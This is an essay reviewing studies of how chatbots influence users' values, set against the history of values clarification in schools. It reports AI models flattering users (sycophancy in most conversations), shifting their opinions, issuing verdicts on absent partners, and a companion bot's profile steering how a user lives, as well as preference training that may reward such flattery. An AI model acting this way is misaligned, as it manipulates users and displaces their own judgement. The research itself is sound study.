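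People who initially disagreed with the model changed their views more, except when it argued that feminism had gone too far, where the researchers found no reliable difference. When the model had no assigned position, the shift was about 0.12 points larger for each additional point towards "too far" on the first questionnaire. One would expect the opposite from a chatbot that only confirmed people's views.

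A rough calculation helps separate the effect of the conversation from that of the assigned position. The two directed shifts, −0.96 and +0.38, average −0.29. If an assigned position moved people equally far in either direction, something common to all the conversations moved them about 0.3 points towards "not far enough", and the position added or subtracted about 0.67. The shift with no assigned position was 0.37, which is close to the 0.3 common to all the conversations.

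Frantzi and her co-authors attribute it to a political lean that the model acquired in training. That is plausible, since other researchers have repeatedly found GPT models to be left of centre. But other explanations also fit the experiment. The conversations lasted over ten minutes on average and the recorded statements were brief, so some people may have changed their minds because they had thought about the subject for longer. Some may have felt awkward telling the makers of a polite chatbot that feminism had gone too far. Good arguments may also be easier to find on one side, whatever the model's leanings.

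The result is closer to everyday use of a general-purpose chatbot than to the thinking-partner experiment by Rahman and colleagues, who forbade their models to recommend anything. It covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation.

### What the model did in its replies

The researchers also used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check what the model said in all 452 transcripts for six techniques: validation (enthusiastic praise for the user's insight), new evidence, leading questions, hedging, changing the subject and reframing. They first coded 57 transcripts by hand, using 38 to refine Gemini's instructions and holding back 19 to test the result. Gemini's coding matched the human coder's about 92 per cent of the time.

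Approval and reframing turned up almost everywhere. The model praised the user in at least 94 per cent of conversations in every condition and reframed what they said in about 98 per cent. The conditions differed more in how the model argued:

| | No assigned position | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 0.38 towards "too far" |
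| Conversations with new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations that addressed the user's own reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |
| Conversations coded as sycophantic | 98% | 87% | 87% |

When the model had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it hedged in 89 per cent of conversations and changed the subject in 55 per cent, both much more often than in the other conditions. It addressed the reasons given by 92 per cent of users who already agreed, but by only 25 per cent of those who disagreed. The version arguing that feminism had not gone far enough addressed opponents' reasons 83 per cent of the time.

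This pattern doesn't quite show that evidence and engagement are what change people's minds. The model with no assigned position offered new evidence less often than the "too far" version, yet moved people about as far. The researchers also didn't assign the techniques at random, so a conversation might contain more evidence because the user was curious and already open to persuasion. To find out which replies have an effect, someone would have to run the same conversation without the evidence, or without the praise, and compare the results.

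### Sycophancy and opinion change

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or avoid challenging its user. Frantzi and her co-authors counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge. Disagreeing too softly to contest the user's view could count as avoiding a challenge. They found no link between sycophancy and how far people's opinions moved. The estimated difference was −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25.

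The absence of a link is weaker evidence than it seems. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.54 to 0.44, so the true difference could be larger than the whole shift produced by the model with no assigned position. There were also very few conversations without sycophancy for comparison, perhaps three among those where the model had no assigned position. Each conversation was coded only as sycophantic or not, which doesn't distinguish one compliment from ten minutes of flattery.

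Users did rate the sycophantic conversations as more persuasive and more in line with their own views, and they felt better afterwards. Their ratings of persuasiveness did not differ between the three conditions, even though one version of the model had shifted opinion more than twice as far as the others.

Approval may still do harm that this experiment could not detect. It might make people more certain of a view they already hold, or reassure someone who has wronged a friend that they have nothing to apologize for. Neither effect would necessarily change a person's score on a scale about feminism.

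### Why neutral chats changed nothing in Hong Kong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that neutral conversations had no effect, which appears to contradict the result for feminism. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

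In half of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter judgement if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later, although only 26 people were in this comparison.

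In the other half of the conversations, a friendly chatbot asked about things like whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. The average rating was almost identical before and after these chats. This is compatible with the result of the feminism experiment, because people there discussed the subject they were rating, whereas nobody would expect a conversation about dogs to change a person's opinion of nepotism.

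In the Hong Kong study, the persuasive chatbot pushed every first rating except an exact 5 towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift in that direction anyway when people give them a second time. The average for the neutral chats could conceal the same drift, because high ratings that fell would cancel out low ratings that rose. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, a chatbot that discussed the manager's conduct without trying to change the rating would have made a better comparison, and would have helped to settle whether discussion changes moral judgements when it isn't meant to persuade.

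Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally convincing and liked them about equally. As in the feminism experiment, their impressions gave little indication of how much a chatbot had influenced them.

### From clarifying values to judging for the user

Experiments like these can measure influence, but they can't show how often chatbots give verdicts in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to look for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of the things they looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgements to the assistant and so gives its values a chance to displace their own. They rated it on four levels:

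| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgements, and the assistant settles what is right or wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |

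Behaviour very like that of a values clarification teacher gets the best score on the scale. Sharma and colleagues cite Rogers and hold that each person must discover their own values, which explains the resemblance. However, the scale measures whether users hand over their judgement, so it can miss subtler influence. The thinking partners in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues would presumably have scored "none", yet their users' priorities still shifted.

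Severe cases were rare, making up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. If a chatbot has a hundred million conversations a day, the number the researchers use as an illustration, that would still mean between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily.

The researchers also looked for two related problems: replies that could distort a user's picture of reality, and replies that make value-laden decisions or write personal messages on the user's behalf. They report rates by subject only for all three problems combined. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one or more of the problems. The rate was around 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for roughly 40 per cent of all conversations. An average over all uses therefore understates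 how common these problems are when people want help with their lives.

These rates are approximate. The first classifier discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in tests it wrongly discarded about a tenth of those it should have kept. The second classifier used a four-level scale, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this measure counts a "mild" rating and a "moderate" one as agreement.

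Sharma and colleagues then examined summaries of 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe ratings for value judgements. Claude most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic or narcissistic. It also told users what to do and declared behaviour right or wrong. Users nearly always asked for these judgements, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom objected to the answers. In the severe cases about romantic relationships, some users decided to end a relationship directly because of what Claude had said about their partner.

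A person can ask for a verdict without giving up their own values. People ask friends whether they behaved badly, and sometimes the friend helps them see something they already believe. Sharma and colleagues accept this and treat deference as a risk that does harm only if the resulting judgement doesn't match what the person values. But the assistant usually hears one side of a quarrel, so its verdict on an absent partner may rest on a very partial account. When it judges the partner's character, it is then making a factually doubtful claim as well as a value judgement on the user's behalf.

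### Looking for values that had actually changed

Sharma and colleagues also searched for evidence of actual harm. Users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't reflect their values in 0.018 per cent. In a typical case of such an action, a user sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it because it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no cases in which a user's value judgements had been distorted.

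This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The classifier analysed each conversation separately and relied on signs such as regret or resentment. To be detected, a user would have had to adopt a judgement from Claude, realize that it was not really their own, and return to the same conversation to complain. The method is therefore most likely to miss the people who were influenced most, because they would take the judgement for their own opinion and have no reason to complain. The participants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues would have shown no such signs either.

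The count also isn't zero in every dataset. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they report approval rates for those with signs of distorted value judgements. People who rate conversations are not typical users, so we can't use these cases to estimate how common the problem is.

### What user approval teaches a model

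More troublingly, conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting value judgements received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, as did those with the two related problems. The pattern held within different subject areas, so it can't be explained just by programmers giving bad ratings to broken code. Conversations with signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted had approval well below average, but partly because regret counted as one of those signs.

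These ratings don't prove that users prefer verdicts to questions, because each user rated only the conversation they had. Nobody knows how they would have rated one in which Claude asked what they thought loyalty required. Still, if people found it unpleasant when an assistant took over their judgement, one would expect lower ratings, but the researchers found higher ones.

This matters because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. In the usual procedure, people compare two replies to the same message, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, commonly on the assumption that

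probability of preferring reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then adjust the assistant to produce replies with higher scores. If 60 per cent of people prefer a verdict to a clarifying question, the verdict's score will be about 0.41 higher. Training that only maximized the score would push the assistant to give a verdict nearly every time, even though 40 per cent of people would prefer the question.

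Users' approval after the conversation is also the wrong measure for this purpose. It records whether they liked the reply, and the experiments on feminism and moral judgement both suggest that liking a chatbot reveals little about its influence. Sycophancy improved people's impressions of a conversation whether or not their opinions changed. Training an assistant on such impressions rewards flattery, and verdicts when users ask for them, but does not particularly reward leaving users' values as they were. A therapist whose clients reward reassurance may drift in the same direction, but this affects only that therapist's clients, while ratings of a chatbot can change its replies to millions of people.

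The training signal may be less harmful in practice than thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest, because companies also train on written principles and on examples produced by other models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models directly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw out risky replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best reply from increasingly large batches. The share of risky replies among the winners should have risen with batch size if the model scored them higher than other replies, and fallen if it scored them lower, but it did not change substantially.

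The preference model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it scored replies about the same whether or not they took over the user's judgement. The prompts were deliberately difficult and unlike normal use, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real conversations. But training on such scores won't correct an assistant that already tends to give verdicts, and the users who receive them are unlikely to complain.

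## Deciding what counts as a person's own value

A guide who asks fair questions without judging the answers still has to decide whether those answers show what the person values. When a student says she values honesty, a teacher can take her word for it, look for proof, or treat the remark as something people say out of convention. An assistant that keeps a profile of its user faces the same choice.

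### The seven criteria applied to honesty

Raths, Harmin and Simon looked for proof that a value was a person's own. Suppose a sixteen-year-old says she values honesty. Her parents punished lying when she was small, but she says she now believes in honesty for her own reasons. Last month, after thinking about it for a weekend, she admitted to a teacher that she had copied a friend's homework. She is proud of admitting it and has told her class about it. But she lies to her parents most Saturdays about where she is going.

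The table applies the seven criteria, as Dabdoub lists them, to her case. The last column gives the order that Kirschenbaum and Simon preferred in 1973.

| 1966 order | Criterion | Evidence | Result | 1973 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen freely | Her parents instilled it, but she says she would choose it anyway | Doubtful | 5 |
| 2 | Chosen from alternatives | She could have kept quiet about the homework | Pass | 3 |
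| 3 | Chosen after reflection | She thought about it for a weekend | Pass | 4 |
| 4 | Prized and cherished | She is proud of owning up | Pass | 1 |
| 5 | Affirmed to others | She told the class | Pass | 2 |
| 6 | Acted on | She owned up | Pass | 6 |
| 7 | Acted on repeatedly | She lies most Saturdays | Fail | 7 |

Kazepides (1977), in *The Logic of Values Clarification*, points out that something had to meet all seven criteria to count as a value. Anything that met only some of them was a "value indicator", a category that also included goals, attitudes, interests and worries. So by the 1966 rules, honesty is not yet one of the student's values. Her teacher would try to help her turn the indicator into a value, perhaps by asking whether she ever finds it hard to be honest at home. The teacher would not tell her to stop lying, and the student could equally well remove the mismatch by deciding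 that honesty matters less to her than she thought.

Independence from her parents could meet all seven criteria, even though honesty does not. She chooses to go out on Saturdays when she could stay at home, has thought about what happens if her parents find out, looks forward to it all week, tells her friends, and does it repeatedly.

This result is uncomfortable but has some merit, because people overstate their commitment to values that sound good, and what they do every week is often better evidence of their values than what they say in class. A teacher who wrote down only "honesty" as the student's value would have missed what her behavior showed.

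But the criteria are too strict in another way. If she feels guilty every Saturday night, most people would take the guilt as a sign that she does value honesty and is failing to live up to it. The 1966 criteria exclude any value that a person holds but often acts against. They also favour values that people get regular opportunities to act on. Raths and his co-authors remarked that a single attempt at making pottery would not qualify as a value, which implies that a weekly pottery class might. Someone who has had only one occasion to be brave cannot meet the seventh criterion, however well they behaved. Kazepides objected more generally that the criteria lump together tastes, habits and moral convictions, so that anything that meets them counts as a value.

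### From checking a value to finding one

Kirschenbaum thought the criteria were of limited use to someone who did not yet know what they valued, since a student has to think of a possible value before checking it against the criteria. In 1973 he and Simon therefore renamed the seven criteria "processes" and moved prizing and affirming to the front of the list.

The new order changed where the search for values begins, but not which candidates qualify, because a value still has to meet all seven conditions. Under the 1966 list, the student starts from a choice she has made, such as owning up about the homework, and asks how she made it and whether she is glad. Under the 1973 list, she starts with what she cherishes and only then looks at alternatives and consequences, so she might begin with her friends or her Saturdays and never mention honesty.

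Kirschenbaum and Simon deliberately gave feeling a larger role by making it the starting point for identifying possible values. They complained that schooling "forces us to deny our feelings", and they expected that people who could not recognize their own feelings would be badly prepared for decisions nobody could yet foresee. Choice, reflection and action remained on the list, so a hostile critic at the Catholic Education Resource Center overstated the case in writing that values clarification virtually equated values with feelings. But starting from feeling does make some values easier to miss. People seldom feel strongly about honesty until someone lies to them, so a student asked what she cherishes may leave out the things she takes for granted.

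In *Incoherence and Contradiction in the Values Clarification Movement*, Ryan judged that later changes to the method had not made it more coherent. The reordering, at least, did not solve a problem with the idea of free choice, and may have made that problem easier to see.

### Ellrod's objection to free choice

Ellrod raised this problem in a 1992 survey of philosophies of moral education. As Dabdoub summarizes it, children arrive at school with values they mostly did not choose, and without those values they could not prize or cherish anything. A process that depends on these earlier values cannot produce new ones free of outside influence.

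The student, for example, spent her weekend weighing her teacher's anger against the shame of keeping quiet. To find silence shameful, she must already have cared about something, such as fairness or being trustworthy. If she had chosen that concern freely, she must have based the choice on an even earlier one. This chain goes back to her early childhood, when she cared about things because of her temperament and upbringing and had chosen none of them.

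So if "chosen freely" means chosen without any influence from unchosen values, the only choice that could pass the first criterion is one made for no reason at all, which Ellrod called a "pure, groundless existentialist choice". A choice like that would be closer to tossing a coin, and it is hard to see why it would be more her own than something her parents taught her.

Rogers thought that people have sound preferences of their own beneath the values they take over from others. But a small child's liking for warmth and company doesn't supply a view about honesty. In practice, people get such views mostly from other people. A teacher who adds nothing to a student's values therefore leaves in place whatever the student has absorbed from family, friends and advertisers.

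### Preferences that people build while answering

Ellrod's argument is about where values come from. Decision researchers have instead questioned whether people have an answer at all before someone asks.

In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles that were worth about the same on average. One might give a near-certain chance of winning $4, and the other a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had only been reporting how much they wanted each gamble, choosing and pricing would have produced the same ranking. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the sums of money when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing.

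Baruch Fischhoff, working with Slovic and Lichtenstein, applied the same idea to values in 1980. They argued that when a question is unfamiliar, people may have no settled view, and how the question is asked helps create one. In a 1991 article, Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions that researchers make, one that people have an answer ready for almost any question about what they value, and the other that they have a few basic values and have to work out the rest when asked.

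Suppose a teacher asks a student whether she would report a friend who cheated in an exam. She may say yes if they have just discussed the classmates who studied hard, but no if they have just discussed what friends owe each other. She could be sincere both times, because she has never had to rank honesty against loyalty.

This does not mean that people make up all their values on the spot. Few people in the experiments had priced gambles before, and adults' scores on values questionnaires tend to be fairly stable over the years. The student can have a lasting commitment to honesty but no settled view of how it compares with loyalty. But people usually ask for guidance when two things they care about conflict, which is when they are most likely to be making up an answer as they go.

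### What could still make a value one's own

Together, these arguments rule out the idea that everyone has a finished set of authentic values for a guide to uncover. They are compatible with the more modest idea that a value is a person's own because of how she regards it now.

The philosopher John Christman proposed something like this in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it. If the student learns that her father insisted on honesty because a business partner had cheated him, she may well think he was right to teach her that. If she learns instead that he wanted her to report on her mother, she may reject the rule. The test can therefore give different results for the two upbringings, even though she would have chosen neither.

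A similar test works for preferences that people form while answering. The student's view that honesty outranks loyalty can begin in a conversation and still become her own if she gives the same answer when the question is worded differently, comes back to it on another day, and sticks to it when doing so means giving something up. A promise can also begin in a conversation, and people still regard it as the speaker's own.

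One objection is that she judges her upbringing by standards she got from it, and a thoroughly indoctrinated person would also approve of their indoctrination. The objection is right that nobody can examine their values from a neutral position. But most people's values come from several sources that disagree, so they can use one to question another. Someone who has only ever heard one view cannot do this, so we have good reason to doubt that their approval means much. Authenticity is therefore a matter of degree, and later experience can always overturn a judgment about it.

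If this reply is right, a non-directive guide can no longer claim to only reveal values the person already had, because the conversation may have helped to form them. Sharma and colleagues ran a rough version of the same test when they looked for users who regretted what they had done with Claude's help.

### Value cards and thick models of value

AI systems that record values need some rule for what to write down. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed deciding this through an interview. They wanted to collect values from many people so that developers could train AI models on them. A chatbot asked each person how a model should respond in a difficult situation and what they thought was important to pay attention to. It then wrote up the answers as a "values card".

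The cards went into a "moral graph", which is a collection of entries of the form

(context, card 1, card 2)

where participants judged card 2 to be wiser than card 1 in that context. For example, the context might be a friend asking whether her novel is any good. Card 1 could be about saying exactly what one thinks, and card 2 about finding out what the friend hopes to learn from the answer. The graph would record that the second is wiser here without claiming that it is wiser everywhere.

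Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said they had a better idea of what was important to them after the interview. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. People would say the same whether the interview had revealed their values or helped to create them. They also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, as psychologists have known since the 1940s. It would be stronger evidence if people could pick out their own card from a set that included cards written for others.

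In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), including Klingefjord and Lowe, argue that AI developers usually represent values as preference rankings or free text, and that both are inadequate. A preference ranking can show that someone puts career above relationships, but not whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. It also omits why someone holds a value, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Free text can include reasons, but it doesn't commit the developer to any view of what a value is or how values fit together, so a slogan can pass for a value.

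As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a family of structured representations that would separate values from passing tastes and addictions, represent values that people share, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. If a user asked for help with their health, an assistant built on such a model might establish that by "health" they meant vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues also want these models to distinguish a change of mind the person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by manipulation. This distinction is close to the modest idea of authenticity described above. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

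Their most useful argument here is that an interviewer needs some theory of what values are to choose which comparisons to ask about, since there are infinitely many. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, the interviewer has to know that telling the truth when it is unkind and keeping a promise under pressure are good cases to ask about.

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. Raths and his co-authors made much the same claim for their seven criteria. The comparison is only partly convincing for either. Edelman and colleagues want their models to favour values that most people would recognize as legitimate, such as love, responsibility and community. This rule excludes addictive scrolling, as they intend, but it could also exclude an unusual way of life that only a few people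 understand.

### Profiles drawn from a month of chatting

In an interview, people at least know that their values are the subject. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether an AI model could work out people's values from ordinary conversation. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. The group was highly educated but reported 15 cultural identities. Each person chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics ranging from rodeos to burnout.

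The participants also filled in a questionnaire with three items for each of Schwartz's nineteen values. The researchers then had a model predict each participant's answers using only the chats. In interviews lasting about two hours, participants looked at a map of the topics they had discussed, rated answers that a model had written in their name, and compared the value chart based on their own questionnaire answers with the one based on the model's predictions, without knowing which was which.

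The model's answer matched the participant's exactly on 30 per cent of items and came within one point on 64 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered 4 on the six-point scale would come within one point half the time if people's answers were spread evenly, and more often if they clustered around the middle. Agreement was highest for humility and achievement. It was close to zero for the freedom to develop one's own ideas, protecting one's public image and the security of society.

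Participants rated answers written in their name from 1 to 6 for how much they sounded "like me". On questions that the participants had made up themselves, answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, while deliberately opposite answers averaged 2.27. But answers from a model given only a person's nineteen questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, so a month of conversation added little by this measure. The ratings also mixed style with substance, since an answer could express a participant's belief in words they would never use, or sound like them but express the wrong belief.

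By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, although only 7 thought it can have them. Eighteen accepted that the map of their topics was accurate. In the blind comparison, 15 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire and 5 preferred the one the model had inferred from their chats. Some of the five had good reasons, since a questionnaire is also an imperfect record of someone's values. One had misread several items, and another thought that Koreans like her tended to choose answers in the middle.

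Seventeen participants worried about companies building profiles like these. Their belief that AI understood values is also weak evidence that it did, as Yun and colleagues recognize, because each of the model's answers came with a fluent explanation. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, and the model gave it 2, explaining that it was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up, but he read the explanation and seemed to agree with it. The model took another participant's mention of a cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. He laughed at that inference, but a more plausible one might have persuaded him too.

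Profiles can also start from people's judgements instead of their conversation. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, had a model write a short description of the values that could explain how a person had judged various examples. These descriptions kept more than 70 per cent of the information in the examples that was useful for predicting the person's other judgements. Prediction is a harder test than asking whether someone likes their profile, but a description can predict what a person will say without including the reasons that person would give.

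### Mistaking one value for its neighbour

Some errors arise before there is any profile, when a model has to name the value behind a single remark. For example, Schwartz's original list of ten broad values has no separate entry for honesty, which falls under benevolence, meaning care for the people close to us. But if a student says she owned up because rules are rules, a model could just as easily classify her remark under conformity.

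In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They assembled 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and had two people label each text independently. They then asked language models to name the value each text expressed most clearly and two alternatives. Twenty models gave reliable enough output for the main analysis. On average, these models put the expected value first for 68 per cent of the texts and among their top three for 89 per cent.

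About half of the errors involved values next to each other on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as the models' general preference for certain labels would produce. Several errors ran mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
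| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

So a model may record a demand for equal treatment as kindness to friends, or respect for an inherited custom as obedience. Across all the texts, these errors made openness to change look 4.9 percentage points more common than it was, and conservation 3 points less common. In a different setting, Yun and colleagues found that their model similarly overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. A user with traditional values therefore has more reason than most to check what an assistant has written about them.

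People found the task hard too, and the two human labels for a text agreed only 62 per cent of the time. But ambiguous texts explain little of the models' errors, because the models scored only 71 per cent on texts where both people had chosen the expected value. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma, reached 86 per cent. Most of the models that Chetvergov and colleagues discuss individually are small and can be downloaded by anyone, so the strongest current assistants may do better. However, the researchers had selected texts on which two AI models already agreed, and real conversations are usually less clear. They also tested the models only in Russian and gave them no definitions of the values.

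### What the AI methods leave unchecked

Compared with the seven criteria, both ways of recording values from conversation are lenient:

| Criterion | Value-card interview | Profile from casual chats |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | No separate check | No check |
| Chosen from alternatives | Partly, when people compare cards | Only if the user mentions alternatives |
| Chosen after reflection | During the interview | Only if the user reflects aloud |
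| Prized | The person endorses the card | The model infers it from what the user says |
| Affirmed to others | To a chatbot | To a chatbot |
| Acted on | At most, the person's own account | The user's own account |
| Acted on repeatedly | No check | No check, though a habit may come up more than once |

Both methods rely heavily on what people say and hardly at all on what they do. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2. On reflection she found the lower score fair, because she cared about nature a lot but did little for it. The model's score was wrong by the questionnaire's standard but right by the sixth of the 1966 criteria. It may have been right by luck, however, because the model treated silence as indifference, and people can regularly act on a value without mentioning it to a chatbot. Treating silence this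 way also produced the mistake about national security.

In principle, an assistant with a long memory could apply the seventh criterion better than any teacher, since a teacher saw a student only in class and for about a year. An assistant could ask a user in March what she had done about honesty since January, and list honesty as a provisional value until she had something to report. It would still depend on her account unless it could also see her messages, spending or location, which few people would want to share for this purpose.

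### When the conversation changes how people see themselves

Checking again after some months works only if the assistant hasn't changed the person's answer in the meantime. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives an example of how it might. A user describes an awkward conversation at work, and Claude replies that they were brave. The user may not have thought of it as bravery before, but now has a word for what happened and perhaps a slightly different story about who they are.

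Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, looked for such an effect on personality traits. They had 92 American adults rate how well 20 traits described them, talk to GPT-4o for between 5 and 15 minutes, and then rate themselves again. Half of them discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed things like why cats are popular on the internet. GPT-4o filled in the same scale 100 times, and the researchers used its average ratings to calculate how far each person was from the model:

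distance = |person's rating of trait 1 − model's rating of trait 1| + … + |person's rating of trait 20 − model's rating of trait 20|

With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, the average distance in the personal group fell from 4.19 to 3.83. In the other group it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

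The shift was small, averaging just under 2 points per trait across 20 traits, on a scale of 0 to 100. It could also have happened without people copying the chatbot. If GPT-4o rated itself highly on pleasant traits, anyone who felt better about themselves after a friendly chat would have moved closer to it. A comparison with a chatbot that had a noticeably different personality would help settle this. Li and colleagues also report that people in the personal group became more like one another, but they tested this on 1,035 pairs formed from the same 46 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

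Li and colleagues found that people whose self-image moved closer to the model's tended to enjoy the conversation more. Rahman and colleagues found no such link between users' ratings of a chatbot and changes in their value priorities. The first experiment measured how people saw their own traits and the second measured their values, and someone can see herself as more outgoing without caring more about company. Li and colleagues also measured the shift only once, straight after the conversation.

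A stored profile could make a brief shift last longer, because it influences the next conversation. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a companion study based on conversations with Day, reproduces one such profile. It describes a person whose wish to be good and caring sometimes leads to self-sacrifice, and who needs a companion to "gently challenge their self-sacrificing patterns". Profiles like this then guided how Day talked to each participant. An inference about someone's values had become a plan for changing how they lived. If that person puts themselves first more often six months later, the assistant will be able to record the repeated action but not to determine how much of it the assistant caused.

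## The values the guide brings along

A plan to challenge someone's self-sacrifice assumes that people can give up too much for others. Many people would agree, but a woman who thinks a good daughter puts her parents before her own plans might want help doing that. Nobody could have found this assumption by reading the chatbot's instructions, which did not mention values.

Teachers have long known that students learn values that aren't part of the lesson. *Mining the Values in the Curriculum*, published by the American educators' association ASCD, uses the term *hidden curriculum* for the personal and social instruction that students pick up from everyday school life, for better or worse. Grading is a simple example. In ASCD's *On Transmitting Values*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni recalls teaching ethics at Harvard Business School, where he had to limit the number of top grades and fail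 a tenth of the class. Students there would have learned to compete even if he had praised cooperation in every lecture.

### What students learned from the rules

Teachers of values clarification promised not to tell students what to value, but they did have rules about how to choose. By following the rules, students practised certain values:

| Rule | What a student learns by following it | Value |
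|---|---|---|
| Choose freely | My own decision counts for more than someone else's instruction | Autonomy |
| Weigh alternatives and consequences | A considered choice is better than an impulse or a habit | Reflection |
| Listen without condemning | Other people's views deserve a hearing | Tolerance |
| Act on what you say you value, more than once | Words without deeds don't count | Consistency |
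| Tell others what you value | People stand up for their convictions | Openness |

Kirschenbaum acknowledged much of this in 2000. As Dabdoub recounts, he wrote that the method had implied respect, justice, empathy, honesty and integrity all along. In his account, students learned respect by listening carefully to one another, fairness and empathy by considering other points of view, and honesty and integrity by closing the gap between their words and their deeds. What the exercises could teach may differ from what students absorbed, since a student can listen quietly to a classmate and still despise him.

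Kirschenbaum also decided that these values had not been enough. He wrote that the method's "fatal flaw" was taking traditional values for granted. He and his colleagues had assumed that students already knew right from wrong well enough to choose responsibly once they had examined their feelings and the alternatives. The method therefore depended on what students had learned at home as well as on its own rules.

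Critics had made similar lists much earlier. The psychologist Milton Rokeach published his in 1975. According to Taffee, it included broadmindedness, independence, self-awareness, courage, logical consistency and concern for the future. Rokeach objected that teachers were bringing these values in "through the back door" while claiming to be neutral. He had little against the values themselves, which resembled the ones he wanted schools to teach openly.

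The charge of secrecy is only partly fair. Raths and his co-authors wrote in 1966 that, by their own values, it was bad not to use the valuing process. In their 1975 position paper, Kirschenbaum, Simon and their colleagues openly ranked critical thinking above impulse. They claimed neutrality only on controversial issues, where the teacher accepted every viewpoint and asked everyone further questions. They argued that, in this limited sense, a teacher could honestly tell parents that the school was not imposing a set of values. But few parents who heard this would have guessed that the lessons favoured independence.

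Smitch (1977), in *A Historical and Logical Analysis of the Values-Clarification Movement*, argued that most teachers who used values clarification did not know they were giving moral education. The handbooks told them that nobody had the right values to pass on, and that they could start after a single workshop. Smitch did not survey teachers, so his "most" is a guess, but he found a good deal of moral judgement in the instructions.

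Smitch's best example is the word "clear". The 1966 book describes people who are clear about their relationship to society as positive, purposeful, enthusiastic and proud, and others as apathetic, flighty or too ready to conform or dissent. A quiet, modest person with settled convictions hardly fits the first description. Smitch also cites a 1962 report by James Raths, Louis's son, on pupils in the fifth to eighth grades. They did well on standardized tests, but Raths was also judging what kind of students they ought to be when he found that they lacked "purposefulness" and did not seem genuinely involved in their work.

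Someone also had to decide how many tests a value must pass, and whether a particular student's value had passed them. By Smitch's count, the number of tests rose from five in 1962 to seven in 1966 and seventeen by 1973. Kirschenbaum had worried about how proud of a belief a student had to be, and who would judge. He feared that he and his colleagues would become "another type of moralizer", making people feel guilty for missing a criterion.

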